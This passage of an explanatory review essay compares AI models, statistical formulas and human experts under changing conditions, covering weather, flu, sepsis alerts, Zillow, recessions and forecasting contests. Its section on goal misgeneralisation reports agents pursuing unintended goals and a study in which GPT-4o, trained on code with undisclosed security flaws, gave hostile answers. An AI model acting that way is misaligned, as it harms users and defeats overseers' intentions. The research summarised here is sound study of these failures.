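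Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, reply that the comparison was still unfair, because HRES describes one possible course of the weather while the AI models estimated an average over many. Their study instead compared three systems that issue probabilities by producing at least 50 different forecasts for each occasion: two AI models, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, and the European Centre's physics-based ensemble. The test covered temperatures over land in 2022.

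| Forecasts of record heat in 2022 | Physics-based ensemble | WeatherNext 2 | WeatherGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records hotter than every forecast in the set | 39–45% | 9–17% | 11–21% |
| Improvement in Brier score, three days ahead | (baseline) | 24% | 21% |
| Records that happened for each one expected, three days ahead | 1.48 | about 0.97 | 0.94–0.96 |

The physics-based forecasts were too similar to one another, so records were too often hotter than every forecast. A simple formula fitted to the forecasts' errors in 2018 and 2019 cut the share of such records to 9–16%. But the corrected forecasts predicted more records than occurred, and their Brier score was worse than either AI model's.

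Wessel and colleagues found that the ranking depends partly on which temperature data the forecasts are checked against. Not every grid square has a thermometer, so meteorologists reconstruct past temperatures by combining observations with a physical model. Two widely used reconstructions gave 622,799 and 795,818 heat records for 2022, but only 317,268 records appeared in both. The AI models clearly did better when checked against one reconstruction and had mixed results against the other. They also did better against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, but by a smaller margin. About half of the station records were hotter than every AI forecast, while 62–63% were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble.

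The later study is the better guide for choosing a system for heat warnings, because people who plan for a heatwave need to know how likely it is. But it covers only one variable in one year, and the European Centre has since made its ensemble more detailed. Wessel and colleagues also say that their results do not rule out limits on extrapolation. A temperature that breaks the record in London may be ordinary in Seville, so a model could forecast many local records using what it learned from other places and still fail, as FourCastNet did, on an event stronger than any in its training data.

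Recent successes in forecasting cyclones also leave that possibility open. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three AI models on 178 tropical cyclones and found that the two in operational use beat the physics-based ensemble by a larger margin near cyclones than over the world as a whole. WeatherNext Cyclones, described in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, predicted the paths and strength of storms from 2023 to 2025 about as accurately as leading operational models did in forecasts made a day or more later. It was trained partly on a worldwide database of past cyclones, so its training data included strong storms, which Sun and colleagues had removed from theirs.

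Most AI weather models also start from a description of the current atmosphere that a physics-based system produces. They depend on theory for their inputs and much of their training data, so the comparison between learning and theory is less clear-cut than it appears from the scores.

### Alphabets in the wrong order

A weather model always faces the same kind of task, whereas the letter puzzles used to challenge language models in Communications of the ACM test whether a system can handle an unfamiliar kind.

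In an ordinary letter-string puzzle, "a b c d" changes to "a b c e", and the solver has to change "i j k l" in the same way, to "i j k m". In *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell (2024) began by giving the solver an alphabet with some letters out of place. If "e" and "m" have swapped positions, for example, "a b c d" changes to "a b c m", and "i j k l" should change to "i j k e". A solver who follows the usual alphabet will wrongly answer "i j k m".

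People remained highly accurate when the alphabet was reordered, but GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 became less accurate. The models could usually identify the next letter in the new alphabet, so they had the information needed for the puzzle but failed to use it. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models' success with the ordinary alphabet depended on its resemblance to their training data. Claire Stevenson and colleagues (2024) similarly found that children and adults carried their skill over to Greek letters and symbols, while language models did not.

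Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu, who had earlier reported that language models could solve such analogies, disputed this conclusion the same year. They argued that the new alphabets tested counting, because the solver has to track each letter's position in a long list. When they let GPT-4 write and run short programs to count, it solved the altered puzzles about as well as people did. A later study by Lewis and Mitchell confirmed that the models did badly on simple puzzles, but found that people also did badly on complicated ones.

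Both sides' results can be right. GPT-4 by itself was less flexible than a person, but much of the gap disappeared when it had a tool. A hospital would care how well the whole system performs, while a psychologist who wants to know what the network has learned has reason to test it alone. These models are now several generations old, so their scores are little evidence about current ones, but researchers are having the same disagreement about tools over a newer test.

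### Games without instructions

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI, began as a set of puzzles with coloured grids. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. People no longer have a large advantage on the first version of the test. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, has verified scores on that version of 98% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 97.5% for Claude Opus 5.

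In March 2026 the foundation released a harder test, described in *ARC-AGI-3*. The test is a set of simple games without instructions. A player has to find out by trial and error what each action does, what counts as winning and how to win. The designers avoided language and general knowledge and relied only on basic expectations about things such as objects, much like Spelke's core knowledge. People can solve all of the games. The score depends partly on how many actions a system needs compared with people, so a score of 60% does not mean that a system finished 60% of the games.

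| Date in 2026 | Best verified result | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March (release) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra, provider's context management | 99.9% |

A harness is the software that passes the state of the game to a model and carries out the moves it chooses. The foundation uses the same standard harness for every company's model and treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models' scores. The harness for the 99.9% result used features that OpenAI had designed to manage its model's context, the text available to the model. *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article in The Next Web, points out that the jump from 62.7% to 99.9% was therefore not progress over time. OpenAI says its model has saturated the test, while the foundation says it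 is not claiming the model has general intelligence.

The difference of 37 points matters because a model with fixed weights can learn a new game only from what stays in its context. As the record of moves and results grows, the software has to shorten or drop parts of it. If it drops the one move that revealed a rule, the model may have to discover that rule again. Good context management could help a model use what it has already found out. The standard harness would then understate the model's ability by letting it lose earlier moves, a limit not imposed on human players.

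But the scores alone don't show how much the added software contributed, or how much similar software would help other companies' models. Software features that help with any long task would be useful in a hospital, while features that happened to suit these games might not be. The same model scored far below perfect in one result and almost perfectly in the other, so anyone who quotes either score has to say which system produced it.

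It is also unclear why scores rose so quickly between March and September. The models may have become better at unfamiliar problems in general, or companies may have trained them on many games of this type, so that by September the hidden games were new cases of a familiar kind. Researchers could find out by testing the same models on a new type of problem that no company had prepared for.

Either way, the claim that learned systems cannot work out new rules by experiment no longer fits the evidence. Felin and Holweg treat choosing what to try and learning from the result as central to human reasoning, and the games require both. The games are easier than a changing world in one important respect, because a player knows from the start that the rules are unknown and must be found. The clinic's program had no such warning when the new disease arrived, and ARC-AGI-3 does not measure whether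 a model would detect that a familiar rule had stopped working.

### Competence with the wrong aim

In all these tests, the researchers knew what a good answer was and checked whether the system could produce it. A system may also show goal misgeneralisation, which means that it keeps its skill in a new setting but uses it for something nobody wanted.

The standard example comes from CoinRun, a computer game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a program by rewarding it for getting the coin, which was always at the far right of the level. They then moved the coin to random places. The program still avoided the monsters and jumped the gaps, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

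During training, "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" led to the same actions and rewards. The program could have learned either, just as a thousand green emeralds fit both "green" and "grue". Its inductive bias favoured the position over the coin. In another of the researchers' games, a program earned rewards by opening chests with keys, and keys were scarce during training. When the researchers tested it with more keys than chests, it kept collecting keys it could not use.

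If the program had fallen into the first gap, the failure would have been obvious and relatively harmless. Goal misgeneralisation is harder to detect because the system still shows many signs of competence. If the researchers had scored CoinRun by how often the character survived to the end of the level, the program would have appeared to cope well with the change.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Rohin Shah and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert player. When the researchers replaced the expert with a player who chose the wrong order, the program followed that player and collected penalties. It had learned to follow its partner, which worked as long as the partner knew the right order.

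Narrow training can also change a language model's behaviour broadly. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues gave GPT-4o further training on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied computer code with security flaws and did not mention them. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to code. When the researchers repeated the training with the same flawed code, but changed the requests so that the user asked for it to teach a class on security, the model did not give such answers. The difference in behaviour therefore came from the context in which the assistant had supplied the code.

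Accurate prediction is only part of good judgement. Suppose the cheapest treatment in a hospital's records has always been the most effective, and a program learns from those records to recommend it. A better but more expensive treatment then becomes available. The program might predict the results of both treatments perfectly, and so have an excellent Brier score, but still recommend the worse treatment if it had learned to minimise cost.

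More varied training can reduce the problem. In CoinRun, putting the coin in a random place in about 2% of the training levels made the failure much rarer. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), by Karim Abdel Sadek and colleagues, explains why a few exceptions may not be enough. Standard training maximises the average reward. If the coin is in an unusual place in only one level in 1,000, a program that always runs to the right loses at most 0.1% of the reward on average, so training does little to change it. But in that one level its regret, the difference between the best possible reward and the reward it gets, is as large as it can be. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that a program which keeps its largest regret small cannot have learned the wrong aim in this way. In simple maze-like games, methods based on this idea were more reliable than standard training,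 although they did not always succeed. They work only if the training includes some levels in which the two aims require different actions, and the hospital's records contained no patient for whom the cheapest treatment was the wrong one.

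## Field records of systems and experts when conditions changed

In CoinRun, the researchers knew what had changed because they had moved the coin themselves. When a system fails in ordinary use, investigators have to work out afterwards what changed, often from incomplete records.

### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends used Google searches to estimate the share of visits to American doctors that were for flu-like illness. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published the official figures a week or more late, so searches might give an earlier warning. Google's engineers compared 50 million search terms with the official figures for 2003 to 2007 and combined the 45 best matches into a formula. *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) reports that the formula's estimates for 2007–08 had a correlation of 0.97 with the official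 figures. The paper adds that correlation is a weak test, because estimates of 2, 3, 4 and 5 correlate perfectly with true values of 12, 13, 14 and 15.

In 2009 Google Flu Trends, a formula for estimating flu levels from Google searches, missed swine flu, which spread outside the usual winter season. The engineers had compared 50 million search terms with only 1,152 data points, so many terms matched by coincidence or because they were seasonal too. They had removed searches about high school basketball, an American winter sport, but the formula was still partly detecting winter, which had coincided with flu throughout the training records.

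Google rebuilt its formula for estimating flu levels, using about 160 search terms. From August 2011 the new version overestimated flu in 100 out of 108 weeks, and early in 2013 its estimate was more than double the official figure. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) concluded in *The Parable of Google Flu* that the errors were largely avoidable, and suspected that changes to the search engine had contributed. In 2011 Google had started suggesting further searches, which could lead someone with a general question about flu to search for treatments. In 2012 it began offering possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever. The same amount of illness may have produced more of the searches that the formula counted. If so, Google's own changes caused concept drift. Outsiders could not check this because Google never published the search terms.

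Katsikopoulos and colleagues compared Google Flu Trends with a rule that predicts this week's share of doctor visits for flu will equal the share in the CDC's latest report. From March 2007 to August 2015, the rule was wrong by 0.20 percentage points on average and Google Flu Trends by 0.38. The CDC later revises its reports. With the first versions, which are all a forecaster would have had at the time, the errors were 0.27 and 0.42. Using the figure from a year earlier gave an error of 0.73, so the rule needed a recent figure.

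The idea for the rule came from the psychological observation that people rely on recent experience when conditions change quickly. But the rule produced these forecasts, not anyone's intuition, and it used last week's count of real patients, which Google's formula did not. The searches still contained useful information. Over a shorter period, Lazer and colleagues found an average error of 0.49 points for Google Flu Trends, 0.31 for a model based on past CDC reports and 0.23 for the two combined.

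Castle (2021), in *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, argues that the rule did well because it adapts, not because it is simple. Suppose flu visits have been steady at 2%, then jump to 5% and stay there. A model fixed at 2% will be wrong by 3 points every week until somebody refits it. The rule is wrong by 3 points only once, because its next forecast is 5%. However, its forecasts also repeat the noise in each week's figure, and they are too low while an epidemic is growing exponentially. If cases double every week, the forecast is always half the true number. In *Reply to commentaries on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, Katsikopoulos and colleagues add a rule that continues the latest trend. It would come closer during exponential growth but, like the people who continued the latest slope, would still predict too few cases.

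### Hospital programs during COVID-19

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Hundreds of American hospitals have used a program from the medical records company Epic that scores each patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score is high. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted the program's alerts before and after the first COVID-19 cases arrived.

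| | Three weeks before | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the 24 hospitals | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

Some of this was covariate shift, because hospitals had cancelled planned operations and the remaining patients were sicker on average. But having fewer healthy patients cannot explain the whole rise. Even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have set off an alert, the same 953 alerts among 6,634 patients would have raised the share to only 14%. The other 410 alerts a day required additional patients with high scores.

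Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the alerts were correct. Many of the patients may have been in danger, since more than a quarter of those in hospital with COVID-19 during the first wave died or needed intensive care. But hospitals had designed their response to an alert around bacterial infections, so even a correct alert could have led to unsuitable treatment. At the University of Michigan, nurses complained of too many alerts, and the hospital switched them off in April 2020, within four weeks of admitting its first COVID-19 patient.

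The Epic sepsis model also did badly after the first wave. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* covers two emergency departments in 2023. The model caught 14.7% of sepsis cases there within a six-hour window, 7.6% of its alerts were correct, and its median warning time was zero minutes.

Epic had released a replacement for its original sepsis model in 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that the original used fixed coefficients, whereas hospitals train the new version on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) compared the two on 227,091 visits to four health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. At thresholds that caught 60% of sepsis cases, 13–26% of the new version's alerts were correct, against 7–14% of the original's. The new version's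 threshold score ranged from 14 in one system to 37 in another, so a hospital that copied its neighbour's setting could get very different results. The new version is also a different type of model, so local training may not account for all of the improvement. In August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the original.

A change in how researchers measure accuracy can look like a change in the program. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, scored the new version in two ways. Judged by each patient's highest score, it ranked a patient with sepsis above one without 86% of the time. When every prediction was counted separately, the figure was 62%. A hospital that switched from the first method to the second the next year would record a steep decline even if the program performed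 just as well as before.

Researchers built new programs to detect COVID-19 from chest scans. Michael Roberts and colleagues reviewed 62 such studies in 2021 and found none ready for use with patients. Some studies took their comparison images from children aged one to five, so a program could score well by telling adults from children. Fitting a model quickly to a new disease can thus create a misleading pattern that the old records did not have.

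### Zillow's houses

Zillow, an American property website, ran a programme to buy, repair and resell houses. A machine-learning system helped estimate what each house would sell for some months later. In the summer of 2021 American house prices were rising by nearly 20% a year, and then the growth slowed. Zillow bought 9,680 houses in the third quarter and sold only 3,032. In November it announced that it would close the programme and cut about a quarter of its staff. It also reduced the stated value of its houses by $304 million.

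Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the difficulty of forecasting house prices. According to press reports and shareholders who sued the company, managers had also pushed offers above the program's estimates because Zillow was behind on its target for purchases. Opendoor, a rival, priced houses with algorithms during the same months and stayed in business, which suggests that relying on an algorithm was not enough on its own to make such a business fail. But Opendoor suffered heavy losses the following year, when mortgage rates rose and the housing market weakened.

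A company that buys houses can overpay even if its pricing program is right on average. Suppose the program values houses worth $400,000 at $380,000 half the time and $420,000 the other half, and the company offers what the program estimates. Sellers who know what their houses are worth accept only the high offers, so the company overpays by $20,000 on every house it buys. While prices rise by 1% a month, it can hold each house for five months and sell it for what it paid, before costs. Once prices stop rising, it loses $20,000 on each house, although the program is as accurate as before. An outsider would need the program's estimate, the actual offer and the eventual sale price for each house to work out how much each cause contributed to Zillow's losses.

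### How often models get worse

The Google, Epic and Zillow cases attracted attention because something went wrong. People rarely investigate programs that kept working or that their owners refitted in time. To estimate how often performance declines, researchers need to choose which models to study before they know the results.

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, tested four standard types of model on each of 32 sets of records: two weather measurements in Basel, waiting times at four hospital clinics, flight delays at 15 American airports and the prices of 11 shares. For each of the 128 pairs of model type and record set, they ran 20,000 simulated deployments. In each one, they trained a model on a year of records and compared its squared error at the start with its squared error after a random interval. They report that performance degraded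 with age in 91% of the pairs.

That figure is less informative than it sounds. Vela and colleagues don't say how much worse a model had to get before they counted it as having declined. The airports have airlines and storms in common, and the stocks all belong to one market, so there were far fewer than 128 independent tests. Vela and colleagues also left out records with abrupt changes, so their result applies to slow decline in apparently calm conditions and cannot show how models cope with a pandemic.

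On the same weather records, a simple linear model stayed accurate for years, while a neural network did well for a year and then deteriorated sharply. In some other cases, the typical error remained low but the worst errors grew, so the change would not have shown up in an average.

A model with fixed weights always gives the same answer to the same input, so its expected error can change only if the cases or their outcomes change. Vela and colleagues therefore seem to go too far when they conclude that drift in the data does not fully explain why models become less accurate over time. Their graphs do show that drift can be hard to see in the outcomes alone.

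### Experts in the same pandemic

*How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, 2021) describes a survey from April 2020 in which 140 British experts and 2,086 laypeople answered four questions about the rest of the year. The experts were epidemiologists, statisticians, mathematical modellers, clinicians and one virologist. For each question, participants gave a best guess and a range they thought had a 75% chance of containing the true answer.

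| Question | Experts' median | Laypeople's median | Outcome | Experts' ranges that held it | Laypeople's ranges that held it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths in 2020 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 75,346 | 36% | 10% |
| UK infections in 2020 | 4 million | 250,000 | 6.4 million | 40% | 8% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 10 | 50 | 4.6 | 42% | 10% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 9.5 | 40 | 11.8 | 57% | 20% |

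If people had judged their uncertainty correctly, about 75% of the ranges would have contained the outcome. The experts were overconfident, but much less so than the public. The experts probably did well on the last two questions partly because they had seen early estimates of the death rate, so knowledge of the field helped even with a new disease.

These were quick answers from volunteers found through social media, and the four questions overlap. Asking for a best guess first may also have made the ranges too narrow. Recchia and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to the scientists who advised governments. But specialists elsewhere made similar errors. In mid-March 2020, 18 American disease modellers forecast how many cases the United States would have reported by 29 March. Their combined 80% range was 10,500 to 81,500, and the actual number was 139,061.

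People could at least give an estimate when there was little data to train a model on. *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* (McAndrew and Reich, 2022) describes 13 surveys of experts between February and May 2020, when few public predictions from computer models were available.

Most of these forecasts have no machine forecast of the same quantity to compare them with. An exception is a study from the end of the 2018–20 Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. For *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time*, Munday, Rosello and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 experts over several months about the chance that cases in different areas would pass set thresholds in the following month. They then scored the experts' combined answers against two mathematical models fitted to the previous 60 days of cases. The experts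 and the models did about equally well. The models tended to rank areas by risk better, while the experts overestimated how many areas would have at least two cases. The experts also made large errors in the other direction, giving no chance of 20 cases in the town of Beni in January, when it had 22.

The experts in this comparison had more information than the models, because they could take account of fighting and blocked roads, while the models had only case counts, populations and the positions of the areas. *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* summarises studies in which combined human forecasts predicted new COVID-19 cases at least as well as combined computer models, but predicted deaths less well. Deaths follow cases after a delay, so a model can predict much about next month's deaths from this month's cases.

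### Economists before recessions

*How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) covers forecasts for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. It defines a recession as a calendar year in which a country's output fell. There were 153 recessions, in 12% of the country-years studied. The figures below are for the average forecast of private economists.

| Date of forecast | Recessions forecast, out of 153 | False alarms, out of 1,153 other years |
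|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 8 |
| October of the year before | 14 | 18 |
| April of the recession year | 84 | 27 |
| October of the recession year | 118 | 33 |

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) predicted downturns almost exactly as well as the private economists. BNN Bloomberg (2019) reports a lower count by the economist Andrew Brigden, who found that the IMF had predicted fewer than a quarter of the downturns since 1988 by the spring of the year they happened. An and colleagues found that it had predicted about half by the same season. The difference may come from the choice of countries, since Brigden's list included very small economies such as Nauru.

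Five successes out of 153 makes the economists look less skilled than they were, because each forecast gave only a single best guess. As with record temperatures, an economist who assigned exactly the right probabilities might never forecast the rare extreme.

This defence works less well for later forecasts. Economists began to lower their forecasts in the middle of the year before a recession, so they had noticed something was wrong, but they kept lowering them in small steps. For the United States in 2009, the average forecast started at about 3% growth in January 2008 and took nearly two years to reach the true figure of about −3%. If forecasters used each month's news fully, nobody could predict their next revision from the last one.

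An and colleagues found that economists were also slow to recognise booms. Fear of announcing bad news could not explain this, so the researchers gave more weight to a lack of information and to models that rarely produce large swings. The economists used those models in their forecasts, so the record reflects the models as well as human judgement.

### When a prediction changes the outcome

Economic forecasters face a further difficulty, because people respond to the policies that governments base on their forecasts. In 1976 the American economist Robert Lucas argued that relations found in past data can break down when a government tries to exploit them. The usual example is inflation and unemployment. For years, unemployment tended to be lower when inflation was higher, which suggested that a government could accept more inflation in exchange for more jobs. But suppose, with invented numbers,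 that

unemployment = 6% − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation).

While everyone expects 2% inflation, raising it to 4% lowers unemployment from 6% to 5%. Then workers and firms come to expect 4% and build it into wages and prices, so unemployment returns to 6% while inflation stays at 4%. The equation still holds, but the relation between recorded inflation and unemployment has changed because expectations moved. As with the swab in the clinic, including the extra variable, here expectations, would make the relation stable, although expectations are harder to measure.

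Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, studied the same problem in machine learning. A prediction is performative if using it changes the data. Suppose a hospital posts the expected waiting time in its emergency department. When the posted time is long, people with minor complaints stay away, which shortens the real wait. Each week the hospital retrains its program, which then posts the previous week's average wait. The real wait is 60 − 0.5 × the posted time in a town where people respond weakly, and 88 − 1.2 × the posted time in a town where they respond strongly.

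| Week | Posted time, weak response (minutes) | Posted time, strong response (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 45 | 52 |
| 3 | 37.5 | 25.6 |
| 4 | 41.3 | 57.3 |
| 5 | 39.4 | 19.3 |
| 6 | 40.3 | 64.9 |

In both towns, a posted time of 40 minutes would come true. Each weekly retraining halves the forecast's distance from 40 in the first town but multiplies it by 1.2 in the second, where the forecasts swing more and more widely. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if it is the best one for the data that its own use produces. According to *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026), the standard proofs that retraining reaches a stable model require the data to respond only weakly to the model, relative to how sharply the loss curves around its minimum.

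The second hospital could solve its problem by moving only halfway from the old forecast to the latest wait, so that it would post 30, 41, 39.9 and 40.0 minutes. Relying entirely on the latest wait makes the hospital's problem worse because last week's wait was partly a reaction to last week's forecast. Relying entirely on the latest observation worked well with flu because searches and forecasts did not control the epidemic. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) connects this with the regret guarantees discussed earlier by proving that low regret leads to a form of stability without the usual conditions on the data.

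A model can be stable without being good, like the physician whose typhoid predictions came true because he was spreading the disease. Language models also influence their later training data, since people publish the text they produce. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) describes a proof that repeatedly retraining a model on such data stabilizes if the amount of generated text in it is small enough.

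### How they recovered

Google revised its flu formula three times and closed the service in 2015. In the years after the first revision, the formula's average error was still 0.38 points, the same as for the whole period, even though Google could have detected the drift from the CDC's weekly figures. The rule based on the latest report used those figures directly, so it recovered from a sudden jump within a week.

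The American disease modellers partly corrected their low early estimate. In March 2020 their central estimate for deaths that year was 195,000, and by early May experts in the same series of surveys had raised it to 256,000. The eventual number was 379,705, which fell within their wide 80% range of 118,000 to 1.2 million. Economists had new data every month and still took most of a year to accept that a recession had begun. Recessions are too rare in any one country to give economists the regular practice that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for skilled intuition.

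How quickly people or systems can correct their errors after conditions change depends on how soon they learn the outcomes. Doctors usually learn within days whether a patient has sepsis, but Zillow had to wait months to learn what a house would sell for, and by then it had bought thousands more. Even a program retrained every night would have had to wait for those sale prices.

Retraining also takes more than new data. Vela and colleagues point out that a model's owners need a signal that it is time to retrain, a reliable automatic procedure and constant access to recent outcomes. Retraining can also make a model lose what it had learned before, and hospitals have often avoided doing it automatically because of the risk to patients. Michigan's staff could switch off the sepsis alerts without any of this. They had noticed the extra alerts, which a program could also have counted. Switching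 the alerts off left the hospital without an automatic warning for the patients who did have sepsis.

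## Forecasting contests between people and machines

Few field records include predictions of the same thing by both people and machines, and in those that do, as with Ebola in the Congo, one side usually has information the other lacks. Forecasting contests are fairer because the organisers ask people and programs the same questions and score all the answers by the same rule.

### Why the event has to lie in the future

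Suppose a researcher in 2026 asks a language model how likely it was, at the start of 2023, that someone would detonate a nuclear weapon that year. A low answer may reflect good judgement, or the model may have been trained on reports of what happened in 2023.

Researchers often try to avoid this by backtesting, which means asking about past events that happened after the model's training cutoff. Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *ForecastBench*, explain that this is risky because cutoff dates are usually estimates and later rounds of training can add newer facts. The questions also become useless once a developer releases a model with a later cutoff. A model that can search the web may find the answer there. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, blocked later material in four ways, but a check still flagged some in 1.5% of the search results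 his program kept.

The forecasting website Metaculus (2026) distrusts several claims that programs match the best human forecasters, because the claims rest on backtests, which use questions whose outcomes are already known. In one case, the program beat a human crowd only after the researchers had corrected the program's probabilities but not the crowd's. An informal test on other questions did not reproduce the result.

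If the event has not happened yet, neither people nor programs can look up the answer. Both can read the current news, so the contest tests how well each uses past learning to interpret the present.

Many contests use the Brier score, on which lower is better. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Suppose a forecaster gives three events probabilities of 90%, 70% and 20%, and only the first happens. The squared errors are 0.1² = 0.01, 0.7² = 0.49 and 0.2² = 0.04, so the Brier score is 0.18.

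Forecasters do best under this rule by stating what they believe. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecaster who says 70% has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, compared with 0.30 for saying 100% and 0.25 for saying 50%.

### Experts and superforecasters

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent nearly two decades collecting forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. His book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports that the average expert did about as well as someone who gave every possible outcome the same chance. Simple formulas that only projected recent trends forward did better on these questions, even though the experts had theories about how the world was changing.

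Some people forecast much better than that. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers later ran the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers for a tournament funded by an American intelligence agency. Tetlock and Mellers called about the most accurate 2% of the volunteers "superforecasters". Good Judgment, a company that grew out of the project, now sells superforecasters' predictions.

Even superforecasters are less accurate about more distant events, though they can see further ahead than ordinary forecasters. The Hindustan Times describes a 2015 study by Mellers and colleagues in which superforecasters could tell events that would happen from events that would not as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

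### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a contest that releases new questions every two weeks. Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from records such as share prices and counts of political violence. For example, forecasters might have to predict whether the number of protests in Niger will be at least 10% higher by a certain date. They give a separate probability for each of up to eight dates, from a week to ten years ahead.

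The other half are market questions, taken from websites where people forecast events or bet on them. A price of 36 cents for a contract that pays $1 if an event happens implies a chance of about 36%. In the main contest, forecasters can see the market price from ten days before their answers are due.

In July 2024, 500 members of the public and 39 superforecasters answered questions from a set of 200. Karger and colleagues scored each group's median forecast over horizons of up to 180 days.

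| Brier scores, 2024 | Dataset questions | Market questions | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.118 | 0.074 | 0.096 |
| General public | 0.153 | 0.089 | 0.121 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with the market price | 0.138 | 0.107 | 0.122 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without the market price | 0.138 | 0.133 | 0.136 |

The superforecasters' lead over the best model was far too large to be due to chance. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* objected that such comparisons set one model against the median forecast of a crowd, which is usually more accurate than any one member's. A fairer contest would compare one model with one person, or a crowd of models with a crowd of people.

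Two years later, the gap had nearly closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reports that several programs were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The top one, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several language models. It was also the first program to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

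The p-value for Cassi's program was 0.41, meaning that if the program and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction 41% of the time. The p-values for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. These tests did not detect a difference, which is weaker evidence than showing that the programs and the superforecasters are equally accurate. The institute says the results fit parity better than a lead for the machines.

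The human forecasts still dated from July 2024, and the programs in 2026 answered different questions, so the institute had to adjust the scores for difficulty. For market questions, the adjusted score is the forecaster's Brier score minus the Brier score of the market price on the day the forecasts were due. On the 57 market questions from 2024 that have resolved, the superforecasters scored 0.0830 and the market scored 0.1003, so the superforecasters' adjusted score is −0.0173. Cassi's program has an adjusted score of −0.0220 on later questions.

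The comparison is fair only if beating the market was equally hard in both periods. But prediction markets went from a hobby to a multi-billion-dollar industry in 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. If the extra money has made prices more accurate, beating the market by a given margin is harder now than in 2024, and the comparison understates the programs' skill. The institute says its adjustment becomes less reliable over time and has announced a new round of superforecaster predictions for autumn 2026, which would let it compare people and programs on the same questions.

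### The reply from Good Judgment

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim of parity between machines and human forecasters. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but its objections can be checked. It says the human baseline came from individuals who worked largely alone and had little chance to update their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally work in teams and revise as news arrives. It cites randomised trials in which teams beat individuals.

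Karger and colleagues describe a nine-day exercise in which the superforecasters could see and discuss one another's forecasts after about the halfway point, so the complaint that they worked alone is exaggerated. Good Judgment is right, though, that they could not update their forecasts in the following months.

Good Judgment also objects to the market questions. They are meant to require judgement about one-off events, but one is whether July 2026 will be the warmest July on record, which a program can estimate from climate data. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown, and Good Judgment says nobody has established whether the leading programs make their own forecasts or mostly repeat the market's.

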